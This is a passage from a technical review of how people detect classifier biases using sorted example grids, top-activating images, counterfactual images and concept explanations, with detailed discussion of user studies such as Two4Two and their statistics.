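The second classifier's middle columns are evenly split between snow and no snow for another reason. A picture with a logit of 4 has either snow and an animal worth 3, or no snow and an animal worth 5, and there are equally many of each. If the supply of pictures has more clear-cut animals than doubtful ones, as is common with photographs, pictures without snow will outnumber those with it at this logit, even though snow always raises the score. With twice as many animals worth 5 as animals worth 3, only a third of the pictures at a logit of 4 would have snow.

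Sixt and colleagues designed their images so that the animals' colour gave extra information about the class only when the legs were close to the halfway point. Further from that point, colour gradually became evenly distributed. They expected this to make colour harder to spot than block shape, which differed between clear Peekies and clear Stretchies but not between ambiguous ones.

A bias can also depend on another attribute. The image generator by Schuessler and colleagues can make colour predictive only for animals rotated beyond a certain angle. Suppose a quarter of the animals are rotated that far. Among those, 80% are red at one end of the grid and 20% at the other, while half of the remaining animals are red at both ends. The end columns will then be 57.5% and 42.5% red on average, and with ten pictures in each, the red counts will tie or reverse about a third of the time. The pattern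 is stronger among the rotated animals alone, but each column would contain only two or three of them. If red counted towards Stretchy in rotated animals and towards Peeky in the others, the two effects could cancel completely.

A sorted grid can also make it hard to see that a detector responds to either of two attributes. For example, if a bench detector responds strongly to benches that are wooden or on a beach, its top column will mix wooden benches in parks with metal ones by the sea, so neither attribute is in all the pictures. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent on detectors like this in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. The agent could retrieve high-scoring images, edit them and generate new ones. It found both attributes in four of the five detectors that required the two together, but in only one of the five for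 which either was enough. Li and colleagues suspect that it stopped looking once it had found the first. A person with a grid can make the same mistake, and can't edit the images to check.

Rare attributes may not appear in the grid. If a photographer's watermark appears in 5% of the "very certain wolf" pictures and nowhere else, a random column of ten has a 60% chance of containing no watermark, and a column of 30 has a 21% chance. A single watermarked picture is unlikely to look like a pattern, and the chance of two or more in a column of ten is only 9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, an attribute missing from all ten pictures could still occur in up to 26% of the images in that score range, or up to 9.5% if it is missing from all 30. Such a rare bias can still be serious, because the classifier may be wrong on nearly every picture that has the watermark.

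A sorted grid can't show that a classifier depends on an attribute if that attribute never varies in the available images, however many are sampled. If every photograph shows an animal in daylight, the classifier may depend heavily on daylight, but all the columns will look equally bright. The failure will appear only when someone uses the classifier at night, unless the builder tests it on photographs taken in the dark.

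The columns also don't show an influence that has no consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues found that changing the background sometimes flipped the network's prediction, but about as often one way as the other, so each background appears about as often in one column as in another. The background can therefore decide an individual case even though no background consistently favors one class.

Finally, the reader has to be able to see the attribute. Jacobsen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks rely strongly on spectral regularities, meaning how an image's contrast is divided between coarse and fine detail. Such a regularity could differ sharply between the two ends of a grid without a viewer noticing it.

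## Showing only the highest-scoring examples

If five columns of pictures are too much to take in, the display can show only one end of the range. The builder runs a collection of images through the network, ranks them by a class score or by the value of one internal unit, and shows the top few, sometimes with the bottom few for contrast.

The top of a ranking differs from the end column of a sorted grid. In the earlier example with 1,000 photographs, the "very certain wolf" column was a random draw from 420 pictures, so a second draw would give mostly different ones. The nine highest-scoring pictures are the most extreme of the 420 and stay the same every time.

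A unit in a convolutional network produces a whole feature map, so the builder has to reduce each map to one number before ranking the images. Borowski and colleagues used the average over all positions. Using the largest value instead can change the ranking. A 2×2 map with the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as a map with a 2 in every cell, but its largest value is four times as high. Ranking by the largest value therefore favours images with a strong response in one small spot.

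Whether a grid can show the lowest-scoring images depends on where its builder reads the value. Borowski and colleagues read it before the ReLU step. After that step, many images would tie at zero, so there would be no lowest ones to pick. A two-class logit avoids this problem because its lowest-scoring images are the ones the classifier most confidently puts in the other class. With many classes, the lowest scores for "wolf" might belong to teapots or bridges, and a reader would learn little from them about how the classifier separates wolves from huskies.

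### Real images against synthetic ones

Researchers have often explained internal units with feature visualisations. To make one, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's value. Ideally, the final picture shows only what the unit detects. Real photographs can't isolate a feature in this way. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) point out in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that the highest-scoring photographs for a unit that detects feathers would probably show birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit detects the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky.

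Borowski and colleagues tested whether the synthetic images are more informative. Their first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units of GoogLeNet. In each trial, the participant saw nine reference images with very high values for a unit and nine with very low values. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one with the high value. Every participant did this with real references, synthetic references and no references, and learned the right answer after each trial.

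Participants were right 92% of the time with real references and 82% with synthetic ones. Without references they were close to the 50% that guessing would give. They also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster with real images than with synthetic ones. If we assume that a person either knows the answer or guesses, the share of trials on which they know it is

k = 2 × accuracy − 1,

which makes the gap look larger: 84% of trials with real references and 64% with synthetic ones.

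A second experiment, with 80 units and 23 participants (ten experts and 13 lay people), varied the layout. With a single high-scoring reference image, accuracy was 73% for real images and about 65% for synthetic ones. With nine high-scoring and nine low-scoring references, it was 91% and 72%. Using nine images instead of one and adding low-scoring images both tended to improve accuracy, more so for real images. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly.

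The real references may have had an unfair advantage, because the two photographs to choose between were also real and came from the extremes of activation. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats real images. This seems a good reply for practical purposes, though it leaves open whether participants could have said what the units detect. Even the researchers were often surprised that people had found the right image.

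Later studies also found that real images help people more than synthetic ones. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports an online replication in which 260 people saw either real or synthetic references. Accuracy was 84% with real images and 65% with synthetic ones. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues covered 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with real images was about 80%, and it was higher than with synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both. The larger, newer networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

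Synthetic images have since improved. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generate pictures that produce activations distributed like those of real images. In a study with 42 people and nine internal units, participants were right 95.24% of the time with these pictures, compared with 88.89% and 87.30% for two older methods. The study had no condition with real images, so it doesn't show that the new pictures work better than real ones. The method also starts from the real image patches that activate the unit most, so it still depends on a ranking of real examples.

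### How much the bottom images give away

Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said the low-scoring references were a crucial clue because they made it possible to answer by elimination. If the low-scoring references all show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other one without knowing what the unit detects.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) kept the low-scoring references but replaced the high-scoring ones with images from the middle of the ranking (place 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet-50 network and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, though they should have been guessing.

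With the proper high-scoring images, accuracy had been 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. By the formula above, people knew the answer on 66% of trials for ResNet-50, and they could have known it from the low-scoring images alone on 20%. So most of what they knew depended on the high-scoring images. But the shortcut makes comparisons between networks unreliable. ResNet-50 looked easier to understand by three percentage points, but its accuracy was only 23 points above its own control, compared with more than 26 for ViT-B/32.

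In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), participants see a cluster of 24 images from one end of a unit's range and choose which of two other clusters matches it, one from the same end and one from the opposite end. Each end serves as the target in turn, and the layout has no separate low-scoring references.

Elimination is a problem when measuring how well people understand a single unit, but much less of one when someone wants to understand a two-class classifier, because what the model confidently classifies as a husky is half of what there is to know. A display of both the highest- and lowest-scoring examples is better for that purpose.

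Showing only the top images can also make people overconfident. In their main experiments, Colin and colleagues showed 377 people nine high-scoring images for a feature, with heatmaps and one synthetic image but no low-scoring images. Participants either clicked where the feature appeared in a new image or described it in words. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score of the six on the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions.

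### From internal units to class scores

Borowski and colleagues' task would be almost pointless if it used a class score instead of an internal unit's activation. Someone who has seen nine high-scoring wolf images will pick a wolf over a teapot without having learned whether the classifier relies on snow. In their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues checked how often the reference images had the same label as the test image, to rule out that participants were just classifying. The overlap was low for internal units, but it would be nearly complete for a class score.

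The 92% therefore isn't an estimate of how often people would find a classifier's bias. Three findings may carry over to class scores: real photographs are informative, nine are better than one, and contrast helps.

Top images show a weak bias more clearly than a grid column does. Take the classifier from the previous section that adds 1 to the logit if there is snow and subtracts 1 if there isn't, with evidence from the animal spread evenly from −9 to 9. A picture without snow can't score above 8, so every picture above 8 is snowy. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half of them snowy, about 56 would score above 8. The nine highest-scoring pictures would therefore all have snow, and the nine lowest-scoring would have none. In the "very certain wolf" column of the grid, only 67% would be snowy on average.

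The contrast is this sharp only because the evidence from the animal stops abruptly at 9. If that evidence instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, about 75% of the top nine pictures would have snow. In both cases, a reader could easily overestimate the bias. Snow changes the prediction for only 11% of the pictures in the original example. Those pictures all have logits between −2 and 2, so the grid would show none of them.

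### Predicting the effect of a change

High-scoring examples share many properties, and only some of them raise the score. In the main part of their 2021 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can tell which ones do. They made two copies of a photograph with a very high value for a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed one patch where it lowered the unit's value most and the other where it left the value highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher value.

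The researchers tested 18 units and five types of reference, with 50 online participants for each type. Without references, participants were right 60% of the time, presumably because they guessed that covering something prominent would matter. They were right about 66% of the time with real references and 67% or 68% with synthetic ones, which is not a significant difference between the two. A mixture of real and synthetic images did no better.

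In another condition, accuracy stayed in the same range even though the researchers showed people where to look by blurring everything in the real references except the most important patch. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain the low scores.

Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered does nearly as well, with an accuracy of 63% without any references. High-scoring examples are evidently much better at helping people recognise another high-scoring image than at helping them work out which part of it produces the high score. One limitation is that the patch was 40% of the picture's width and height, so it often covered several things at once.

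### What lies below the top

The experiments so far used images from the very ends of the ranking. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment for two networks, keeping the same references but having participants choose between less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of the unit's values, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The test was reasonable, since an image at the 99th percentile still scores higher than 99% of the others.

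It would matter less if a unit affected the network's answers only when its value was very high. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured, for each of 50,000 images, how much the network's accuracy and its loss (the error that training tries to minimise) changed. The average of the two changes is the unit's impact I on that image. The share of a unit's total impact that comes from its highest-scoring images is then

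share = (sum of |I| over the highest-scoring images) / (sum of |I| over all images).

| Highest-scoring images included | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% | 0.319% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% | 2.007% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% | 13.59% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% | 39.38% |
| Top 50% | 77.46% | 84.55% |

Each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, so they are a sensible place to start, but the other images account for 99.7% of the unit's total impact.

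Showing only the top images would be harmless if the others were just weaker versions of them, and sometimes they nearly are. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to birds across its range of values, though to different types of bird at different values. Another unit, number 136, has high values for snow and skiing and lower ones for dog-like animals. Someone who saw only its top images would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dog-like animals.

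Zimmermann and colleagues argue that their harder test was fair because the units' values tail off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top that might correspond to a different kind of behaviour. Unit 136 suggests that this inference isn't safe, since two kinds of content could occupy neighbouring parts of a smooth curve. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also reports that networks use several ranges of a unit's values in their decisions. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a unit whose examples shift from world news near the bottom of one range to science and technology near the top.

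A unit that responds equally strongly to several unrelated things has top images that have little in common, like the bench detector in the previous section. Borowski and colleagues thought variety among the reference images was one reason some units were hard for participants. On the hardest unit for each type of reference, only four of the ten participants chose correctly.

### A different dataset, a different pattern

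The top images also depend on which collection the builder searched. The clearest demonstration comes from text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and looked up the sentences for which a particular number was highest.

For number 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have looked like a clear explanation of the number. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns for each number they examined.

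Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences by random combinations of the 768 numbers, although the model has no particular reason to use such combinations. Two annotators looked at each top ten, and both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single numbers and 82% of those for random combinations, but in only 14% of lists of randomly chosen sentences. The model places similar sentences close together, so going far enough in almost any direction leads to a cluster of sentences with something in common. A few unusual sentences also appear in many of the lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all the top-ten places, although removing them didn't remove the illusion.

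The full range of values supports a more cautious conclusion. The researchers divided each collection into fifths by the value of one of the model's numbers, much like the columns of a sorted grid, and counted how often each of 915 common words appeared. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the fifths for 23% to 30% of the pairs of number and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. But only 1.9% of the pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. Some of the model's numbers therefore correspond to something general, but far fewer than one collection would suggest.

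A class score is a weighted combination of features. Training chooses the weights to separate the classes, so the top-scoring images will tend to show the right class, but anything else they share is harder to interpret. If the nine top wolves all stand in snow, that could be because the classifier uses snow or because the clearest wolf photographs in that collection were taken in winter. One check is to rank a second collection, from a different source, and see whether the pattern persists. Another is to rank the original wolf photographs by a random combination of features. If those top nine are just as snowy, the snow in the original grid is weak evidence that the classifier uses snow.

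## The sorted grid tested against concepts and counterfactual images

Before testing counterfactual images on Peeky and Stretchy, the researchers tried real faces. Schüßler recounts that this earlier study used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and ran into trouble because participants relied on what they already knew about faces. The paper did not pass peer review. Participants have no prior knowledge of Peekies and Stretchies, and they can learn to tell them apart in a few minutes. Two4Two, the software that draws the animals, also stores every attribute of a picture as a number, so researchers can set the biases exactly.

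### Two biases, one of them useless to the classifier

The position of the movable legs is a number from 0 (fully in) to 1 (fully out). Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48 upwards. In the overlap, the two animals are equally common, so leg position doesn't distinguish them. Sixt and colleagues included the overlap on purpose, because a classifier that could always decide by the legs would be unlikely to learn other features.

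Colour helps only with those doubtful animals, where Stretchies are more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Block shape is mostly cubic for leg positions below 0.45, mostly round above 0.55 and evenly spread in between, so it adds no information beyond leg position. The background colour and the animal's posture (bending and rotation) vary independently of the class.

To find out what the trained network used, the researchers compared its logits for pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute:

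| Attribute changed | Predictions that switched | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The median ignores whether the logit went up or down. R² takes the direction into account. The researchers fitted a straight line to the changes in logit, given the changes in the attribute, and calculated the share of the variation that the line explains:

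R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

If rounder blocks raised the logit by 0.6 in every picture and squarer blocks lowered it by 0.6, the line would fit perfectly and R² would be 1. If more bending and less bending each raised the logit by 0.6 in half the pictures and lowered it by 0.6 in the other half, the typical change would be just as large, but the best-fitting line would be flat and R² would be 0.

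Block shape switches barely more predictions than bending does, and it typically moves the logit slightly less. Sixt and colleagues still count shape as relevant and bending as irrelevant, because only shape's effect has a consistent direction.

That is a sensible definition of a bias, since a bias normally favours one class, but participants may not have understood the question this way. They were asked whether an attribute was relevant "for the system", and bending sometimes decides its answer. A participant who called posture relevant for that reason would have lost a point. Schüßler later wrote that every pixel or feature is marginally relevant to the network, which makes a strict division into relevant and irrelevant partly a matter of convention.

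### How much people found with the grid alone

A new method can only beat the grid if people miss something when they use the grid. The team tested twice whether they do before comparing the grid with any other method.

In the 2021 study by Schuessler and colleagues, 30 online participants saw the long, 30-row version of the grid and rated on a seven-point scale how plausible it was that the network had learned various patterns. The biases in this version were colour and rotation. Of the participants, 83% thought it plausible that the network had learned limb position, but only 43% identified the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most correctly rejected background (83%) and posture (90%), but the description of the questions lists block shape instead of posture, so it isn't certain which statement the 90% rejected. Schuessler and colleagues did not publish measurements of how strongly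 this network used each attribute, and the table above describes the 2022 network.

The second check, reported by Sixt and colleagues, used the ten-row grid and asked participants to judge each feature "relevant" or "irrelevant". The researchers kept 43 of the 50 participants. Of these, 86% were right about the legs, 86% about the background, 74% about block shape and 72% about posture, but only 49% about colour. Participants were right about colour significantly less often than about the legs (P < 0.0001), while the difference between shape and legs was not significant (P = 0.30). These results showed that a better explanation had room to improve on the grid.

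About 49% of participants called colour relevant, roughly what random guessing between two answers would produce. Only 14% called the background relevant and 28% called posture relevant, which suggests that participants were not guessing at random. Since colour was chosen more often than either, some participants had evidently noticed the colour bias, though probably fewer than half.

The overall scores need a similar adjustment. Participants knew from the tutorial that the legs define the two animals. Someone who ignored the grid could get three of the five questions right by answering "relevant" for the legs and "irrelevant" for everything else, or by calling everything relevant. That makes 60% a stricter point of comparison than 50% for the average score, which was 73% in this second check.

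### Counterfactual images from a network that runs backwards

The first alternative to the grid is counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the classifier's prediction to change. Producing them is hard with an ordinary network, which discards information from one layer to the next, so a list of features can't be turned back into a unique image. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible neural network, which can run in reverse, as can the one Jacobsen and colleagues built. *Efficient Counterfactuals from Invertible Neural Networks* (*ECINN*, 2021) takes a similar approach.

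The network turns a picture x into features z = φ(x), and a weighted sum then gives the logit, f = w·z + b, as in the husky example. To raise or lower the logit, the program adds a multiple of the weights to the features and runs the network backwards:

new picture = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

The number α sets the size of the step. Because the last stage is a plain weighted sum, the effect on the logit is known exactly:

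change in f = α × (w·w).

The husky in snow has a logit of 2, and w·w is 3.5. Lowering the logit to −2, a confident "husky", takes a change of −4, so α is −4/3.5, or about −1.14. The snow feature falls from 2 to about 0.29 and the muzzle feature from 1 to 0.43, while husky markings rise from 0.5 to 1.64. Running an invertible network backwards from those values would give a picture of a more plainly marked husky with hardly any snow.

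A list of features chosen in this way could easily decode into a nonsensical picture. To prevent that, the researchers trained the network both to classify the animals and to make the features of real pictures follow a simple, known probability distribution, which encourages realistic pictures when the network runs in reverse. The model was large for a toy problem, with 687 layers and 261 million parameters, and it classified 96.7% of the test pictures correctly.

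Participants saw ten rows of five pictures, as in the grid. Each row showed five generated versions of one real picture, with logits ranging from one class to the other. Participants did not see the real picture. They could follow one animal across a row to see what changed, rather than comparing columns of unrelated animals. Sixt and colleagues expected this to work better than the grid.

However, the rows don't separate the relevant attributes. A step along w changes the legs, colour and shape together, since all three contribute to the logit. The reader learns which attributes change with the score in these generated pictures, but not how much each one matters.

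### Concepts found by factorising activations

The second method compared with the sorted grid was a concept-based explanation adapted from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020). It finds patterns that recur inside the network and shows where they occur in real pictures.

A convolutional layer produces a list of numbers for each position in an image, one for each of its feature maps. The method stacks the lists from all positions in many images into a table V and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

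V ≈ S × P.

Each row of P is a concept, a particular mixture of feature maps. S gives the strength of each concept at each position. If one concept is (2, 1, 0) and another is (0, 0, 1), a position with the values 4, 2 and 3 contains the first concept at strength 2 and the second at 3. To show people a concept, the method picks images in which the concept is strong and highlights the regions where its strength is above a threshold.

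Zhang and colleagues required all the numbers in S and P to be zero or positive, so that concepts can add up but never cancel. This constraint seems to make concepts easier for people to recognise. In their own user study, 157 participants saw a highlighted region and had to say which of five sets of examples showed the same concept. For one network, they were right 74.4% of the time with non-negative concepts and 37.8% with concepts from principal component analysis, a standard factorisation that allows negative values. Participants were about equally confident in both cases.

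The Two4Two network has negative values in its internal layers, so Sixt and colleagues had to drop the non-negativity constraint. They took the concepts from layer 342, which has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, as a compromise between spatial detail and high-level content. Zhang and colleagues had considered the last layer most suitable. The classifier reads its features 299 layers later, from layer 641.

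The researchers extracted ten concepts and kept the five that correlated best with the logit. Even these had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34, so each accounted for just 4% to 12% of the variation in the score. Labeling the columns "Peeky" and "Stretchy" would have been misleading because the concepts correlated so weakly with the classes. Instead, each concept had one row of five example images for its positive direction and another for its negative direction, making 50 images in total.

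Sixt and colleagues predicted that people would do worse with this display than with the grid, because highlighting a region can't separate attributes that occupy the same pixels.

### The main study

The researchers collected complete answers from 240 people, 80 for each display, and each person saw only one display. All were online workers with an academic degree and fluent English. They watched three short videos, about the animals, machine learning and their assigned display, and had to pass a comprehension test after each one. The examples in the videos had different biases from those in the study. Participants earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer.

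In Schüßler's pilot studies, some participants accepted a model they knew to be biased. The main study therefore asked directly about five attributes and required a written reason for each answer. Other studies have instead asked whether a model is fit for use, on the assumption that people will reject a biased one.

The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed little effort or a serious misunderstanding, which left 192 participants: 71 with the grid, 62 with counterfactual images and 59 with concepts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

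| Attribute and correct answer | Grid | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactual images scored 3.7 percentage points higher than the grid, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.441). Concepts scored far lower than the grid (P < 0.001).

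The near-tie results from two differences that partly cancel out. Participants with counterfactual images recognised the three relevant attributes 91% of the time on average, against 79% with the grid, but correctly dismissed the two irrelevant ones only 75% of the time, against 83%. They did significantly better than participants with the grid on legs (P < 0.001) and colour (P = 0.033), and significantly worse on the background (P = 0.033). The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but they corrected the P values for the number of tests.

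The overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions. If relevant and irrelevant attributes had equal weight, the gap would shrink from 3.7 points to about 1.7. For someone checking a medical classifier, a missed bias may be much worse than a false alarm, in which case counterfactual images would look better than the overall score suggests.

Colour affects the classifier more than block shape does on all three measures of importance, yet 93% of the grid group found shape and only 59% found colour. The researchers had expected colour to be harder to spot, since clear Peekies and clear Stretchies differ in shape but come in much the same colours. People were best at spotting the attribute most strongly associated with the score, and some of that association came from the legs. Shape was also a real bias, so their answer was marked correct, but many of them would presumably have given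 the same answer if the network had ignored shape.

### Why concepts did worse than guessing

Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so a score as low as 32% reflects a systematic error, which is visible in the answers for individual attributes. In the concept group, 81% of participants called the background relevant and 68% called posture relevant, compared with 46% for the legs and 32% each for colour and shape. They chose the irrelevant attributes about twice as often as the relevant ones.

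The written answers help explain this. Across the three groups, 38 people expected the display to highlight a relevant attribute completely and consistently, which Sixt and colleagues describe as a common problem with concepts. One participant reasoned that if the legs mattered, only the legs and the nearby spine would be highlighted, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". This is a reasonable inference from a heatmap, but it leads to the wrong answer. Another participant understood the display, seeing that some rows highlighted the animal and not the background, but could conclude only that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation".

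Highlights on an 8 by 8 grid are also coarse. If they often spilled over the edges of the animal, that would explain why so many people thought the background was relevant, but Sixt and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The tutorial videos may have made things worse by explaining each display with idealised, handmade examples, which could have led people to expect the real concepts to be equally tidy.

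These results are strong evidence against the display that participants saw. They are weaker evidence against concept-based explanations in general, because these concepts came from a middle layer, had little to do with the logit, and lacked the constraint that had made concepts understandable in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A defender of the method could say that Sixt and colleagues tested it on a network it wasn't designed for, but practitioners can't always choose the network, and the grid worked on this one without adaptation. A later study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts gave people no benefit over examples, and Schüßler cites it as a partial replication.

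### A background that changed slightly

The false alarms about the background had a different cause in the counterfactual group. About 21% of its members called the background relevant, compared with 4% of the grid group. In their written answers, they correctly noted that the background colour shifted along the rows.

To measure the shift, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to predict a picture's attributes. They used unbiased pictures so that it would not learn to infer one attribute from another. From one end of a row to the other, the position of the legs changed by 0.662 on average, block shape by 0.624 and colour by 0.440, on scales from 0 to 1. The background changed by 0.045, about 5% of its range.

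Of the participants who wrote about the background, 29 saw no change in it and called it irrelevant. Another 21 noticed the change; 9 of them decided it was too small to matter, and 12 took it as evidence that the background was relevant. About 13 people in this group misjudged whether the background was relevant, so the change accounts for nearly all of the errors.

Those 12 people had followed the logic of the display. If a row shows what has to change for the score to change, anything that changes is relevant. The background covers much of the picture, so even a faint shift in its colour is easy to see. Schüßler concludes that the relevance calculated for the images is accurate, but that the images don't communicate it. Printing the measured size of each change could help, though that would need a list of attributes and a way to measure them.

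The measurements also show that the size of a visible change is a poor guide to importance. Block shape changed almost as much as the legs, although changing the legs switches ten times as many predictions as changing block shape. This is probably because the network learned to produce realistic animals, and animals with outward legs usually have round blocks in the training pictures. Someone judging importance by eye from these rows would greatly overrate shape. The study didn't penalise this mistake, because participants only had to say whether shape was relevant at all.

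### Strict rules and loose tendencies

Participants in all three groups expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture, so many of them missed the colour bias. But one participant in the counterfactual group noted that Peekies were more likely to be blue and added, "This is not always true". That participant weighed these exceptions and judged colour "somewhat relevant".

Shape comes close to passing the strict rule, but colour fails at once because blue animals appear at both ends of the grid. This probably helps explain why more participants found shape (93%) than colour (59%).

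To pass the comprehension test, people in the grid group had to reject a statement of this kind, but some of them still reasoned that way. It is evidently easier to recognise the mistake in a quiz than to avoid it when looking at 50 pictures.

The certainty labels were useful to many people in the grid group, and 51 of the 71 referred to them in their reasons. But 14 participants were puzzled to find an animal with plainly inward or outward legs under "unsure". Such cases are to be expected when a classifier adds up several influences, because an unusual colour or pose can partly cancel the evidence from the legs. Someone who thinks the legs define the animal would see these cases as evidence that the classifier isn't using them. That may be why ten people in the grid group called the legs irrelevant, a mistake that nobody in the counterfactual group made.

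Another 35 participants, 20 of them in the concept group, counted how often they saw evidence for an attribute. Counting suits the grid, whose columns sample different score ranges, but works badly with the concept display, which shows the strongest examples of a pattern only loosely connected to the score. Seventy-one participants said they were unsure of their answers.

### Is the grid really as good as counterfactual images?

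The study's two joint first authors have since summarized it differently. In a doctoral thesis, Sixt (2024) reports that the explanation methods gave "only a partial improvement" over the baseline. Schüßler writes that simple examples can be just as effective overall as more sophisticated methods, and recommends using them whenever possible. The results support Sixt's summary better than Schüßler's.

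A P value of 0.441 doesn't show that two methods are equally good. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that an ordinary significance test can produce evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never evidence for it. A study with too few participants will often miss a real difference.

A rough calculation from the percentages in the table gives a standard error of about 2.8 points for the difference between the groups, assuming that each person's five answers are independent. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 2 points in favour of the grid to about 9 points in favour of counterfactual images. If people who get one attribute right also tend to get the others right, the interval is wider.

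To support a claim of equality, researchers can use an equivalence test, described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). They choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. By the calculation above, the study would pass with a margin of 10 points, or half a question per person, but fail with a margin of 5. Lakens recommends setting the margin before the study, but Sixt and colleagues had planned only to test for a difference. So counterfactual images probably don't have a large advantage over the grid in this task, but a moderate one is quite possible.

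The exclusions add to the uncertainty. After the study, two researchers read the written answers and removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group, but only 9 in the grid group. If the display made no difference to exclusion, counts this uneven would occur only about 5% of the time. The preregistered plan allowed the researchers to exclude people who had seriously misunderstood the instructions. But a confusing display will also produce confused answers, so the rule may have removed some people the display had failed to help.

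If everyone excluded had guessed and scored 50%, the average across all 80 people in each group would be 77.3% for the grid and 76.7% for counterfactual images, so the small overall lead would disappear. The advantage for colour would remain, at 75% against 58%. Concepts would rise only to 37%. The exclusions therefore don't explain the large difference between concepts and the grid, and they probably don't explain the finding about colour either.

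Another 145 people were left out of the analysis because they failed a comprehension test twice, skipped a video, ran out of time or withdrew. The researchers replaced them until each group had 80 complete responses. They report only the total number left out, so readers can't tell whether one display was harder to learn than the others.

The results from the two grid groups are another reason for caution about small differences. With the same ten-row grid, people averaged 73.4% in the earlier check and 80.8% in the main study. That gap is twice the one between the grid and counterfactual images in the main study. For block shape, the two grid groups scored 74% and 93%.

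It is unclear how far the results extend beyond Peeky and Stretchy. Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that does badly on these simple pictures would probably also do badly on photographs in which attributes overlap. That is plausible, but a method that does well here might still do badly on photographs. Each picture has one animal on a plain background and varies in about ten known ways, so a reader can check the attributes one at a time. Wolf photographs vary in many more ways, and ten photographs per column might be far too few. Counterfactual images might compare better with the grid there, because each row holds most of the picture constant, or worse, because a convincing wolf is much harder to generate than a convincing set of blocks.

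The grid may be the more practical choice today because it works with whatever classifier is already in use, whereas the counterfactual images in the study required an invertible classifier. A possible gain of a few points would rarely justify replacing a working model. When missing a bias would be serious, though, the better detection of colour is a good reason to look at counterfactual images as well.

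### The missing saliency maps

No group in any of the Two4Two studies saw saliency maps. Schüßler's reasons for leaving them out of the main study are that they are often unfaithful, meaning they don't accurately reflect how the model reaches its prediction, and that they have trouble with attributes that overlap in the picture.

The second reason can't have been enough by itself, because Sixt and colleagues tested concepts, which have the same problem, even though they expected them to do badly. The first is a reason to distrust what saliency maps show, but whether people learn anything from the maps is the kind of question that the researchers say only user studies can answer.

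Saliency maps might have done better than the concepts at showing that the background didn't matter, which the concept group got wrong more often than anything else. A method such as Grad-CAM starts from the class score itself, while the concepts came from a middle layer and barely followed the score. But saliency maps would certainly have highlighted the same area for an animal's legs, colour and shape. The researchers estimate that comparing one more method with the grid would cost about £1,400.

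## Nearest training examples against saliency maps for checking a prediction

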